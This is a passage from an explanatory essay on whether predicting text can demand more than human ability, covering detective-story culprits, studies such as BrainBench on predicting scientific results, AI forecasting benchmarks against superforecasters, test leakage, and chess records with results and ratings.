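The drop is weak evidence either way. Gupta found that accuracy drops particularly when the new names are widely known, and renaming a butler Sherlock Holmes could confuse a model that was following the evidence. A model that recognizes the plot, meanwhile, can match the old culprit to the new name. *WORTH Benchmark* (2026) adds that the test doesn't require models to cite the sentences that point to the culprit, so a correct name doesn't show how the model reached it. The board game largely avoids this problem because its publisher doesn't distribute the case texts online.

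Genre habits are another shortcut. Readers of detective fiction know that the obvious suspect is usually innocent. Suppose that in stories with five suspects, the obvious one is guilty only 4% of the time. A predictor that uses only this fact lowers its average loss from 2.32 bits to 2.16, much less than it could by following the clues. GPT-4 was presumably trained on plenty of detective fiction, yet it scored only three points above chance when it had to answer immediately.

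The wording can also give the name away. If the detective says "The murderer is Miss" and only two of the five suspects are called Miss, a predictor that splits the odds evenly between them loses only one bit on the name. But a predictor that hasn't solved the case also loses 1.32 bits on the word "Miss", so the total is still 2.32 bits. Similarly, if the detective explains the crime before naming the criminal, the name becomes easy to predict, but the explanation is hard to predict. Such clues spoil a test that scores only the name, but they don't make the whole passage easier to predict.

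Hints earlier in the prose offer a shortcut to identifying the culprit. An author who knows that the gardener did it may avoid describing the gardener's thoughts or give him more lines than his role requires. A model could learn to notice these habits from thousands of novels and pick the right suspect without understanding the poison or the alibis. Experienced readers also use such hints.

### How much a mystery can demand

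Doing better than the average reader doesn't require exceptional insight. On most of the *True Detective* puzzles, between 40% and 60% of people chose the right answer, and whenever more than half do, a majority vote is certain to be right. A model that had learned only to average ordinary readers' guesses could therefore beat most of those readers by a wide margin. The people at the top of the website's rankings got 80–90% right without this kind of error-averaging.

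Predicting the murderer's name in a detective story can require an inference that the author never made, so a predictor can need more than the author's abilities. But the inference doesn't require depth, because authors write fair mysteries for people to solve, and a good reader with the same pages and enough time can make the same inference.

Unfair mysteries don't raise the limit. If the murderer first appears in the last chapter, or the author withholds the deciding fact, the clues don't identify the culprit. The best forecast then spreads its probability over several possibilities, even for a more intelligent predictor.

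## A paper's abstract followed by its results

Yudkowsky listed the results section of a science paper among his examples of text that may be harder to predict than to write. Suppose a paper describes a trial of a new drug on 200 people with high blood pressure and then reports that their pressure fell by 8 points. As with the ammonia level in the doctor's report, the writer only has to copy the figure, while a predictor has to work it out from the earlier text. Unlike a mystery writer, who chooses the culprit before planting the clues, the researchers had to run the trial to learn its result. If they could have predicted it reliably, they would have had little reason to run the trial.

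### Where the finding first appears

A paper's results are easier to predict after reading its abstract, because most abstracts state the main finding. If the abstract says that a drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points, a predictor can copy the 8 into the results section without knowing any medicine. It then has to predict only details such as side effects and the margin of error. The task is harder if the results follow only a research question and a description of the methods.

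A model that reads a paper from the top still has to predict the finding once, where it first appears. This is usually near the end of the abstract, after a few sentences of background and method, and sometimes in the title. The abstract therefore moves the hard prediction earlier, when the model has read less about how the authors ran the experiment.

A reader can predict some of the results without understanding the science. Journals prefer positive findings, for example, so a reader can guess that the drug worked. If 85% of the published trials in a field report success, a predictor that uses only this rate has an average loss of 0.61 bits when predicting whether a trial succeeded, compared with 1 bit if it treated success and failure as equally likely.

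### BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested this kind of prediction with BrainBench, a benchmark in which the task is to tell an original abstract from an altered version. They took 200 abstracts that the Journal of Neuroscience published in 2023. Neuroscientists wrote a second version of each, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example by replacing "decreases" with "increases" or swapping the roles of two brain regions. They also had to adjust any later sentence that would give the change away, so that the altered abstract was false but still made sense.

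The researchers ran each version through a model separately, without asking it a question, and computed the version's perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the average log loss per token in bits. They counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice. If both versions have 200 tokens and the model's total log loss is 700 bits on the original and 702 on the altered one, the perplexities are 11.31 and 11.39. These are close, but the two-bit difference means that the model assigns the original four times the probability of the altered version.

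The 15 models, which included versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Galactica, averaged 81.4% on the test, where guessing would give 50%. The 171 neuroscientists who took it averaged 63.4%. They had about ten years of experience on average. The human score rose to 66.2% when the researchers counted only the 20% of answers from people who claimed the most expertise on the item. Models with extra training for conversation did worse than the versions without it, so BrainBench is unusually direct evidence of what next-token prediction can teach.

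The experts worked alone, without a library or ample time. Each judged nine abstracts from anywhere in neuroscience, and the researchers discarded the answers of people who admitted looking things up. If five experts each had a 63.4% chance of being right on every item and made independent mistakes, their majority vote would be right about 74% of the time. Real experts share some mistakes, so a vote would probably gain less. Still, part of the models' lead may come from comparing them with individual experts rather than with the field's combined knowledge.

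In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), Luo, Sun and Love tested whether the skill depends on general reasoning. They trained a small GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, solely on neuroscience papers, 1.3 billion tokens in total. It scored 63%, about the same as the average expert, and a version six times as large scored 72%. A model could therefore match the experts by learning patterns in the specialist literature, without whatever reasoning ability comes from training on trillions of words of general text.

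### The same test backwards

In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) repeated the training with every paper reversed letter by letter, so that "neuron" became "noruen". They trained GPT-2 models of three sizes on the reversed papers and three more on the same papers in the normal order. The backward models did slightly better on reversed BrainBench abstracts than the forward models did on normal ones, though the difference was not statistically significant. The largest backward model and the largest forward model both beat the human experts.

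A backward model processes a paper's conclusion first and its background last, so it never predicts a result from a method. For example, given that rats got lost in a maze, it has to predict that researchers had damaged their hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps animals remember places.

This can work because the probability of a whole abstract is the product of the probabilities of its parts, and in principle that product is the same whether the parts are predicted forward or backward. BrainBench compares the probabilities of whole abstracts, so a model can score well by associating a method with a finding, whichever comes first. The order of the hash and its plaintext made a difference of 256 bits to a predictor with limited computing power. In BrainBench, the backward models had somewhat higher perplexity but picked the original abstract just as often.

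This counts against the idea that the models imagine the steps of an experiment and work out what will happen, since practice at predicting results from methods gave the forward models no advantage. It doesn't rule out understanding, because a person who knows what the hippocampus does can reason in either direction between the damage and the lost rats. But the BrainBench results are no reason to credit the models with more than a very large store of associations, and Luo and colleagues describe them as general pattern learners. The models also found different abstracts hard than the experts did. The correlation in difficulty was 0.69 between models, but only 0.13 between forward models and people and 0.05 between backward models and people.

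Scoring the whole abstract also lets a model recover from an early mistake. In the original study, a model misclassified some abstracts at the first altered word but classified them correctly by the end, because later sentences fitted the true result better. In ordinary next-token prediction, those later sentences could not undo the loss from the mistake on the finding.

### Which of two research ideas works better

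In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) considered BrainBench easy because even a small tuned model scores above 80%. In their own test, the predictor reads a research goal, such as getting past a chatbot's safety training, and independent descriptions of two methods for achieving it. The descriptions contain no results. It then predicts which method did better on most of a set of benchmarks. The test set has 1,585 pairs from conference papers.

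GPT-4.1 alone was right on about 52% of the pairs. Wen and colleagues then trained it on the outcomes of 6,000 older pairs and added a program that finds and summarizes relevant earlier papers. With both changes, it was right on 77%.

Wen and colleagues compared this system with 25 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text. Five people with a background in the topic judged each of 45 pairs, taking about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). When Wen and colleagues picked the best person on each topic after seeing the scores, those individuals were right on 27 (60.0%). The system's lead over them is only two pairs, far too few to show that it predicts better than they do.

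*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) presents a larger collection of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by benchmark score. As in the earlier study, an answer counts only if the model picks the same idea after the two swap places, so random guessing scores 25% rather than 50%. GPT-5 scored 61.1%. Qwen3-8B, a model small enough for a single graphics card, improved from 20.1% to 77.1% after training on the outcomes of other pairs.

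The training and test ideas came from the same years and often from the same leaderboards, so the small model could learn which families of methods tended to win. It did much worse on 705 pairs from leaderboards outside NLP with results from 2024 or later, scoring 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. The best of several related versions scored 49.1%. Most of what the model had learned seems to have been knowledge of NLP.

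The newest test uses models from autumn 2026. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks, such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Half of the proposals aimed to improve a program's score and half to worsen it. The model that proposed each change also made it and ran the changed program. Five models were then given the original code, its score and the change, and predicted the new score.

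| Model | Variation explained (R²) | Direction right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

R² is 1 when the predictions line up perfectly with the outcomes and 0 when they are unrelated. For Opus 5.5, it ranged from 0.39 on dog breeds to 0.94 on spotting toxic comments. Bansal and colleagues didn't test people, so the scores don't show whether any model is superhuman at predicting the outcomes.

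The paper concludes that all five models underestimate large changes. When the score changed by 2 units, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average, a slope of 0.61. But a forecaster who hedges correctly also predicts smaller changes than the extremes that occur, with a slope equal to its R². Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so by that standard its predictions were slightly too extreme.

Evidence is mixed on whether models predict better when they reason in writing first. Wen and colleagues found no benefit from training a model to do so. In the study by Mule and colleagues, a version of the small model that reasoned first did worse than the direct version on the main test (71% against 77%). But the reasoning version did better on the pairs from outside NLP (49.1% against 45.7%) and on the test pairs from the earlier study (67.5% against 63.4%). In the newest test, the three strongest models did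 better with more reasoning, and Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest.

### Experiments in physics, biology and chemistry

In the natural sciences, models do not clearly predict results better than experts do. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) turned recent papers into 405 questions about the outcomes of real experiments, half of them in biology and a quarter each in physics and chemistry. The questions ask for a multiple-choice answer, a number or a short explanation. The 15 models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14% and 26%. Experts answering questions in their own subfields scored about 20%. Guessing would score roughly 10 to 13%, nearly all of it from the multiple-choice questions.

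The experts were much better than the models at knowing which outcomes were predictable. Each person and model rated how feasible it was to answer each question without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, though they did better on questions the experts had rated feasible.

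This matters for next-token prediction because log loss penalizes misplaced confidence. Suppose that half of all yes-or-no results are 90% predictable and the other half are coin tosses. A predictor that can't tell the two groups apart, as with the ammonia report, loses an average of 0.88 bits per result if it always gives 70% and 1.10 bits if it always gives 90%. A predictor that can tell them apart loses 0.73 bits, even if it picks the same answers.

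However, SciPredict used the models' written confidence ratings, which can differ from the probabilities they give to words, and next-token prediction trains those probabilities. On BrainBench, Luo and colleagues measured confidence by the gap in perplexity, and every model was right more often when its confidence was higher. SciPredict shows that the models' written ratings are unreliable, but not that their underlying probabilities are equally unreliable.

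*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap. A model reads a hypothesis, such as that a drug makes a certain gene less active in a line of cancer cells, and up to 16 results from related experiments. It then estimates the probability that the hypothesis is true. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Claude Opus 5 ranked the true one higher about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol about 74%. But their probabilities were generally too low, and by a standard measure of error the models did no better than always answering 50%. The low probabilities were partly reasonable, because half of the hypotheses were true by design, which is probably far more than in ordinary laboratory work. Telling the models that half were true helped only modestly.

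Igoe and colleagues raised an open model's ranking accuracy to 82% by training it on the outcomes. They also trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. Its confidence stayed calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to pick out the true hypotheses, which again suggests that this ability depends on knowing the field.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that a model can choose a plausible approach without being able to predict whether it will work. Given four options, GPT-5.4 picked the approach behind a later scientific advance 79% of the time, but it was right only 49% of the time on yes-or-no questions about whether a study would show a given result by a certain date. These questions come in true and altered versions, much like the abstracts in BrainBench, but the model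 answers them one at a time in words. They are also closer to forecasts of public events, because the model has to predict whether anyone will publish the study by that date.

Language models do much better when the experiment consists of people reading and answering questions. In *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. They predicted 476 effects by comparing the simulated answers between the groups in each experiment. The predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters. Language models are trained on human writing, which contains far more evidence about how people respond to a text than about how a crystal will grow.

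### Checks for leaks and giveaways

None of this would mean much if the results were already in the models' training data. The usual safeguard is to use papers that appeared after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which nothing entered its training data. The journal date isn't enough, because many papers appear online months earlier. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a set of tasks built from biomedical papers, dates each paper by its earliest appearance anywhere, which excluded 95 candidates with earlier preprints. It also rejected the easier method of telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date, because models still use later knowledge.

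To check whether models had memorized the test abstracts in BrainBench, Luo and colleagues looked for text that a model predicts easily but an ordinary compression program finds hard to shrink, a pattern that suggests memorization. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the test abstracts did not. The check is weak because papers known to be in a model's training data looked much the same as papers known not to be. It may detect only text that a model has seen many times. The small models trained from scratch are better evidence, since the researchers chose all the training text and left the test abstracts out.

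New experiments avoid the problem. Wen and colleagues obtained unpublished results for 33 comparisons, and their system was right on 63.6%. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 80%, so this could be luck. Bansal and colleagues also ran new experiments, but they used tasks from old public competitions, so a model could remember what had worked for earlier contestants.

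Even a model that has never seen the paper can sometimes pick out the real result from the wording, since an altered abstract might read less naturally than the original. To check this, Luo and colleagues showed the models only the sentences containing the altered result, without the background and methods. Accuracy fell sharply, so the models had also been using the rest of the abstract. Accuracy also fell when the result appeared among sentences from other abstracts in the same subfield, so a general sense of the topic wasn't enough.

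The obvious shortcut for choosing between two ideas is to pick the newer or more elaborate one, because authors rarely publish a method that loses to older ones. Wen and colleagues compared pairs in which the newer idea won with pairs in which it lost, and their system did about equally well on both. It also held up when they attached the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas. They then had a language model propose hundreds of other possible shortcuts and tested 289 of them. On average, the system scored 81% when the shortcut gave the right answer and 69% when it gave the wrong one. So the system may use some of these shortcuts, but it can't depend entirely on any one of them.

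Mule and colleagues found that rewording the winning idea hardly affected their models. Less reassuringly, nearly all of the models favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version was trained to explain its choices, and the reason it gave was sometimes that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates.

### Chance, breadth and depth

How much of a result anyone could predict depends on the experiment. In the earlier blood-pressure trial, if chance differences among the 200 patients typically shift the measured effect by about 2 points, even someone who knew the drug's true effect exactly would lose about 3.0 bits on the reported figure, rounded to a whole number. A well-informed reader whose forecast is typically off by 6 points would lose about 4.6 bits. A perfect theory of the drug would therefore reduce that reader's loss by only 1.6 bits. The other 3.0 bits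 depend on hidden facts about who enrolled and how they responded.

Computer experiments can involve less chance. Bansal and colleagues had two different models carry out the same 66 ideas. The two scores were nearly the same for 58 ideas, including 25 for which they were identical. Differences in how a model carries out an idea therefore explain little of what Opus 5.5 failed to predict. Some small changes in score may still depend on chance features of the data, which the predictors mostly couldn't see.

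The expert ratings in SciPredict distinguish between results that follow from known principles and results that nobody can currently foresee, but they can't show why the second group is unpredictable. Some of those results may be close to chance. Others may follow from undiscovered laws, and a predictor that went beyond human science would do better only on these.

Much of the models' success so far seems to come from reading widely. Reading the neuroscience papers used to train the small GPT-2 models would take a person about 23 years at eight hours a day. No expert has read them all, but a specialist with a library could find and read the few dozen that bear on a single abstract. Averaging probably helps too, because a single study may be wrong by chance, and a model trained on hundreds of related studies can learn what they report on average. Scientists do the same when they pool studies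 in a meta-analysis.

None of these tests shows depth. BrainBench barred outside help, and the NLP researchers spent nine minutes on each pair. In SciPredict the experts had useful background material for part of the test, but the best models beat them by only a few percentage points. To show depth, a model would have to predict results that specialists still couldn't predict after weeks of reading the literature.

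Predicting a paper's results can take an ability that no specialist has. For decades, this was true of papers that gave the chain of amino acids in a protein and then its measured shape. The chain largely determines the shape, but no specialist could reliably work out the shape from the chain, and laboratories often spent months or years measuring a single protein. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a network that DeepMind had trained on public data about proteins, predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. It learned from sequences and measured structures rather than from prose, so it is only weak evidence about language models. But it shows that published results can contain a pattern that specialists couldn't use and that a network could learn from examples.

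## A news story that reports what happened next

On 17 July 2025 The Guardian's live blog reported that Ukraine's parliament had confirmed Yulia Svyrydenko as prime minister. The reporter only had to follow the vote, but a model predicting her name without having read about the vote has to forecast Ukrainian politics. Yudkowsky included news stories among his examples for this reason, and suggested that perhaps no human is smart enough to foresee some of the events they report. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, turned this report into a forecasting question for language models, along with tens of thousands of others.

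### What anyone could have known the day before

On 16 July, part of what would decide the vote was already in print, such as which candidate the president supported. Members of parliament may also have made private promises, and some may not have made up their minds. A predictor that reads only published text can use only what is in print, however intelligent it is.

Suppose everything in print supports a 70% chance that a bill will pass tomorrow. As with the ammonia report, the lowest possible average loss is 0.88 bits, which a forecaster achieves by saying 70%. A forecaster who says 60% loses 0.91 bits on average, and one who knows nothing and says 50% loses 1 bit. Because the vote is so uncertain, perfect judgment reduces the average loss by only 0.12 bits compared with knowing nothing.

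Superhuman foresight would help only if the published record contains more than experts have found in it. Suppose experts give each of many bills a 70% chance of passing, and 70% of them do pass. A better forecaster might tell from the same newspapers which half of the bills had a 95% chance and which half had a 45% chance. Its average loss would then fall to 0.64 bits.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, define the best possible forecast in this way, as the probability of each outcome given everything published by a certain date. They prove that any loss beyond that forecast's has two sources: evidence the forecaster didn't find, and probabilities that don't match the evidence it did find. Take a forecaster that misses the articles separating the two groups of bills and also says 90% every time. It loses 1.10 bits on average, of which 0.64 are unavoidable, 0.24 come from the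 missed articles and 0.22 from overconfidence. A forecaster that found the right articles but didn't see what followed from them would also give the wrong probabilities, so a mismatch with the evidence can mean poor reasoning as well as poor calibration. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events it calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.)

### Remembering the news instead of foreseeing it

In ordinary training, a model seldom has to forecast the vote. Developers usually shuffle the training text, a convention that *The Order Is The Message* (2026) traces to classical statistics, where random order makes proofs easier. A model may therefore read an interview with Prime Minister Svyrydenko before it reads an article about who might get the job. If 200 documents name her as prime minister, only the first few the model reads can give it new information about who got the job. After that, the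 model can lower its loss as much by recalling her name as by forecasting it.

Zhao and Zhu (2026) show in *Specialists Learn Faster* how well recall works across documents. They invented 25,000 people and generated 1,000 short biographical records for each, dated from 2000 to 2024, in which people sometimes change jobs. They then trained small language models on the same records in either date order or random order. Well before the end of its first pass through the data, the model trained in random order did well even on batches it had not yet been trained on, because earlier records contained much the same facts. The model trained in date order did well on the years it had just been trained on and poorly on the others.

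Reading in date order would not necessarily teach a model to predict change, either. Most of the invented people still had the same employer in the next record, so the model could usually predict the employer by repeating the last one. Much real news is similar, since most governments are still in power a week later.

A few developers train models on text in date order. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) describes models trained first on text from before the end of 1999 and then, step by step, on later text. Training on shuffled text also includes some real forecasts. If a village council's vote appears in one local newspaper and nowhere else, the model can't have learned the result from another document. But its training data probably includes very little about that council, so even an excellent predictor might do no better than guess that the proposal will pass.

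### AI systems against superforecasters

The best test of foresight is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Some questions are about data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and similar websites. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update from the institute, the best model was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The institute expected AI to catch up in late 2026.

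*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that the best entry came from the company Cassi AI, whose system searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. If this system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance 41% of the time. For entries from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%. The test therefore found no clear difference, which doesn't show that there is none.

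Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast*, objecting that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems keep improving. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare forecasts on different questions and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also argued, in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), that questions about data series favour AI. In April, superforecasters still led the nearest AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better). By July, Cassi's system was slightly ahead of them on those questions too.

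However, a forecaster can score well on market questions without much foresight, because ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared their scores with what they would have scored by copying that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 had done worse than if they had copied the price. None had reliably done better, after Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the median superforecaster came closest.

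Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares bots with people on the same new questions. In the first months of 2026, ten professional forecasters and a much larger field of bots answered 99 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The bots could not see the professionals' answers. Metaculus pooled the forecasts of the professionals and of the leading bots, then scored the two teams against each other, with zero meaning equal accuracy. The bot team scored −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, compared with −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Individually, nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

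A bot then won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. A bot from the startup Preseen had come third in the spring 2026 cup, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that even a few top superforecasters were no longer confident of beating the bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that bots came first, second and fifth in the summer cup, which ended on 5 September. Hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak beyond the passengers of one ship. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot.

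This was a real test on future events, but the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. The scoring also favoured entrants who were closest to the right answer for longest, so a bot could gain points by updating its forecast as soon as news appeared. Telling the Future, whose author works with Preseen, calls such successes "exhibition results".

### How a test can give away the answer

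Waiting for events to happen takes months, so researchers often backtest instead, which means asking a model about past events after its knowledge cutoff. The model can't have read about them in training, but it can find the answer with a search tool unless the tool hides everything published after the event. Chandak and colleagues warn that date filters in ordinary search engines are unreliable. A news site may update an old article after the event, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened later.

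Even a small leak can matter. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters, describes a backtest in which AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of the search results. If the system read 20 results for each question and the leaks were spread at random, about 28% of questions would have at least one leaked result. Knowing the answers to fewer than 3% of the questions in advance would be enough to explain the whole lead.

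Chandak and colleagues used stored monthly copies of news sites instead of live search, and showed models nothing from the month before a question's closing date. News stories sometimes report an event long after it happened, so the researchers also looked up when the answer to each test question first became known and removed questions that had been settled too early.

The questions can also leak their answers. Chandak and colleagues had a language model write their training questions from about 248,000 news articles, and more than 40% of the questions they selected contained the answer. Training on questions without removing these leaks made a model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for leaked answers.

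### Training models on dated news

After removing leaks and other faulty questions, Chandak and colleagues had about 52,000 questions, all about events up to April 2025. They used them to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model. For each question, the model received up to five excerpts from older news and produced an answer and a probability that the answer was right. Its reward depended on both. On 302 questions about events from May to August 2025, the trained model scored better than GPT-OSS-120B, a model about fifteen times its size, on a version of the Brier score. Some larger models still gave the right answer more often. Training on the questions in date order made no notable difference, possibly because each question came from a different article, which left less repetition to exploit.

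Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes a similar project by the startup Mantic. Mantic trained GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 yes-or-no questions and tested it on a Metaculus tournament from the second quarter of 2025. The model's score, defined as 100 × (1 − the average log loss in bits), rose from 38.6 to 45.8. This means the loss fell from 0.61 to 0.54 bits per question, slightly below that of leading general models such as Gemini 3 Pro. But the training questions ran until December 2025, well after the tournament. A question about the autumn can reveal what happened in the spring, so some of the improvement could come from hindsight.

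Ye and colleagues trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates up to February 2026, and tested it on events from March to May. For each training event, the model searched for news and made forecasts as of several dates before the outcome, seeing only articles available by each date. Training raised its accuracy on the main test from 41.6% to 50.5%. Its Brier score, summed over all possible answers, improved from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would score 0.771. Even after training, its log score was worse than that of the crowd's forecasts, as were those of every other model tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

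To find out what had improved, Ye and colleagues collected the articles that the model had found before and after training, and gave each set to several models, which made forecasts without searching. The articles found after training improved the Brier score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06. When neither had any articles, the trained model was still ahead by 0.035. This means that much of its advantage did not depend on the articles.

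### Calibration, pooling or foresight

A model can improve its probabilities without getting any better at picking outcomes. When Ye and colleagues used a common variant of their training method, the model became overconfident but its accuracy stayed about the same. Training a model not to be overconfident can therefore lower its loss considerably, even if it learns nothing new about politics or markets.

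Combining forecasts also improves accuracy, for the same reason that averaging observers' readings does. Mantic's best combination of five forecasts used two from its trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, and it beat each model alone. In the Metaculus comparison with professionals, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Much larger teams did worse because they included weak bots. A market price also pools many people's opinions, so it is a harder standard to beat than one expert.

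Much of the rest seems to come from how much the systems can read. Telling the Future says that AI's judgment is generally worse than people's and that its main advantage is in research, where a model can do a week's worth in half an hour. Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels for another. An Amharic speaker could have done the first and a Vatican correspondent the second, so the system's advantage here is breadth and speed rather than depth.

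Betting profits are the strongest sign that AI can find something the crowd has missed. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Theo Summer, a founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, according to Hindustan Times. But millions of people use such markets, so some of the most successful will have been lucky. A bot can also make money by reacting to published news faster than other traders, which doesn't require predicting far ahead.

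AI forecasters have also shared the blind spots of human experts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats top humans on standard forecasting questions, but that both have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, both gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics that year, which the newsletter counts as another underestimate. Repeated errors in the same direction suggest that the systems rely on much the same assumptions as people.

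So far, calibration, pooling and wide reading explain most of the success, and no test shows foresight beyond that of any expert. But experts may not have reached the limit. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular forecasters did 60 days ahead. Regular forecasters had evidently missed a great deal that was knowable, and superforecasters may be missing things too. Weather forecasts become no better than chance after about 15 days because the atmosphere is chaotic, but nobody knows the corresponding limit for elections or wars. A system that reliably beat both the market price and a team of superforecasters with ample time would show that the published record contained something they couldn't find.

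## A chess game recorded with its result and the players' ratings

A political forecaster can't see private promises, but a chess player sees the whole board, and the written record of a game contains every move. Databases usually store games in a plain-text format called PGN. A header gives facts such as the result and the players' ratings, and the moves follow. This is a very short game in simplified form, with invented ratings:

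```
Result: 1-0    White's rating: 1120    Black's rating: 1090
1. e4 e5   2. Bc4 Nc6   3. Qh5 Nf6   4. Qxf7#
```

The result 1-0 means White won. White's bishop and queen both attack the pawn on f7. Black overlooks the threat, and the queen takes the pawn, giving checkmate (#).

A rating measures a player's strength and changes with each game. In the Elo system, the gap d between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

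expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A player rated 200 points above the opponent should score 76% of the points. Beginners are rated around 500, and the strongest human players reach about 3000 online.

### The result after the moves or before them

If the result comes last, a predictor has to judge who will win. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) collected 1.07 billion finished games between players rated at least 1800 on the chess website Lichess. White won 49.1% of them, Black won 44.7%, and 6.2% were draws. A predictor that knew only these shares would lose an average of 1.27 bits per game on the result. Ratings reduce the loss. If draws are ignored, a predictor that knows White is rated 200 points higher loses 0.80 bits instead of 1. The moves usually help more, and after checkmate the result is certain.

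Predicting a game's result from a position also requires judging the players. An extra pawn may be enough for a grandmaster to win, but a game between beginners is still open. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games, with both players' ratings placed before the moves. Allie's predictions correlated with real results about as well as the evaluations of Stockfish, a leading chess program, which searched a million positions each time. Allie sometimes did better, perhaps because it was given the ratings and Stockfish wasn't.

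Some results depend on facts the moves alone don't show, such as whose clock was about to run out. According to Badanin, 24.5% of blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, end because someone runs out of time.

*The Chess Transformer* put the result first. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) describes language models trained on lines that begin with the result, sometimes together with both ratings. A predictor reading such a line can use the result to predict the moves:

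P(move | White wins) = P(move) × P(White wins | move) / P(White wins)

Suppose that White, in some position, plays a brilliant sacrifice in 20% of games and wins 80% of those. In the other games, White plays a quiet move and wins 45%. White then wins 52% of all games, and the sacrifice appears in 0.16/0.52, or 31%, of those wins. A header that records a White win therefore raises the probability of the sacrifice from 20% to 31%, but the quiet move is still more likely. The header also makes mistakes by Black more likely, such as the knight move that allowed checkmate in the short game above.

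Using the header well therefore requires an estimate of how often each move leads to a win between these two players. But the result contains only 1.27 bits, so on average it can't save more than that on the moves. Badanin's games average 66.5 moves, counting both sides, so the saving is at most about 0.02 bits per move. The order of the record also can't create a gap like the one for the hash, because a predictor that hasn't seen the result can make a separate forecast for each of the three possible results and take a weighted average, which takes only about three times the computing.

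### Predicting people's moves

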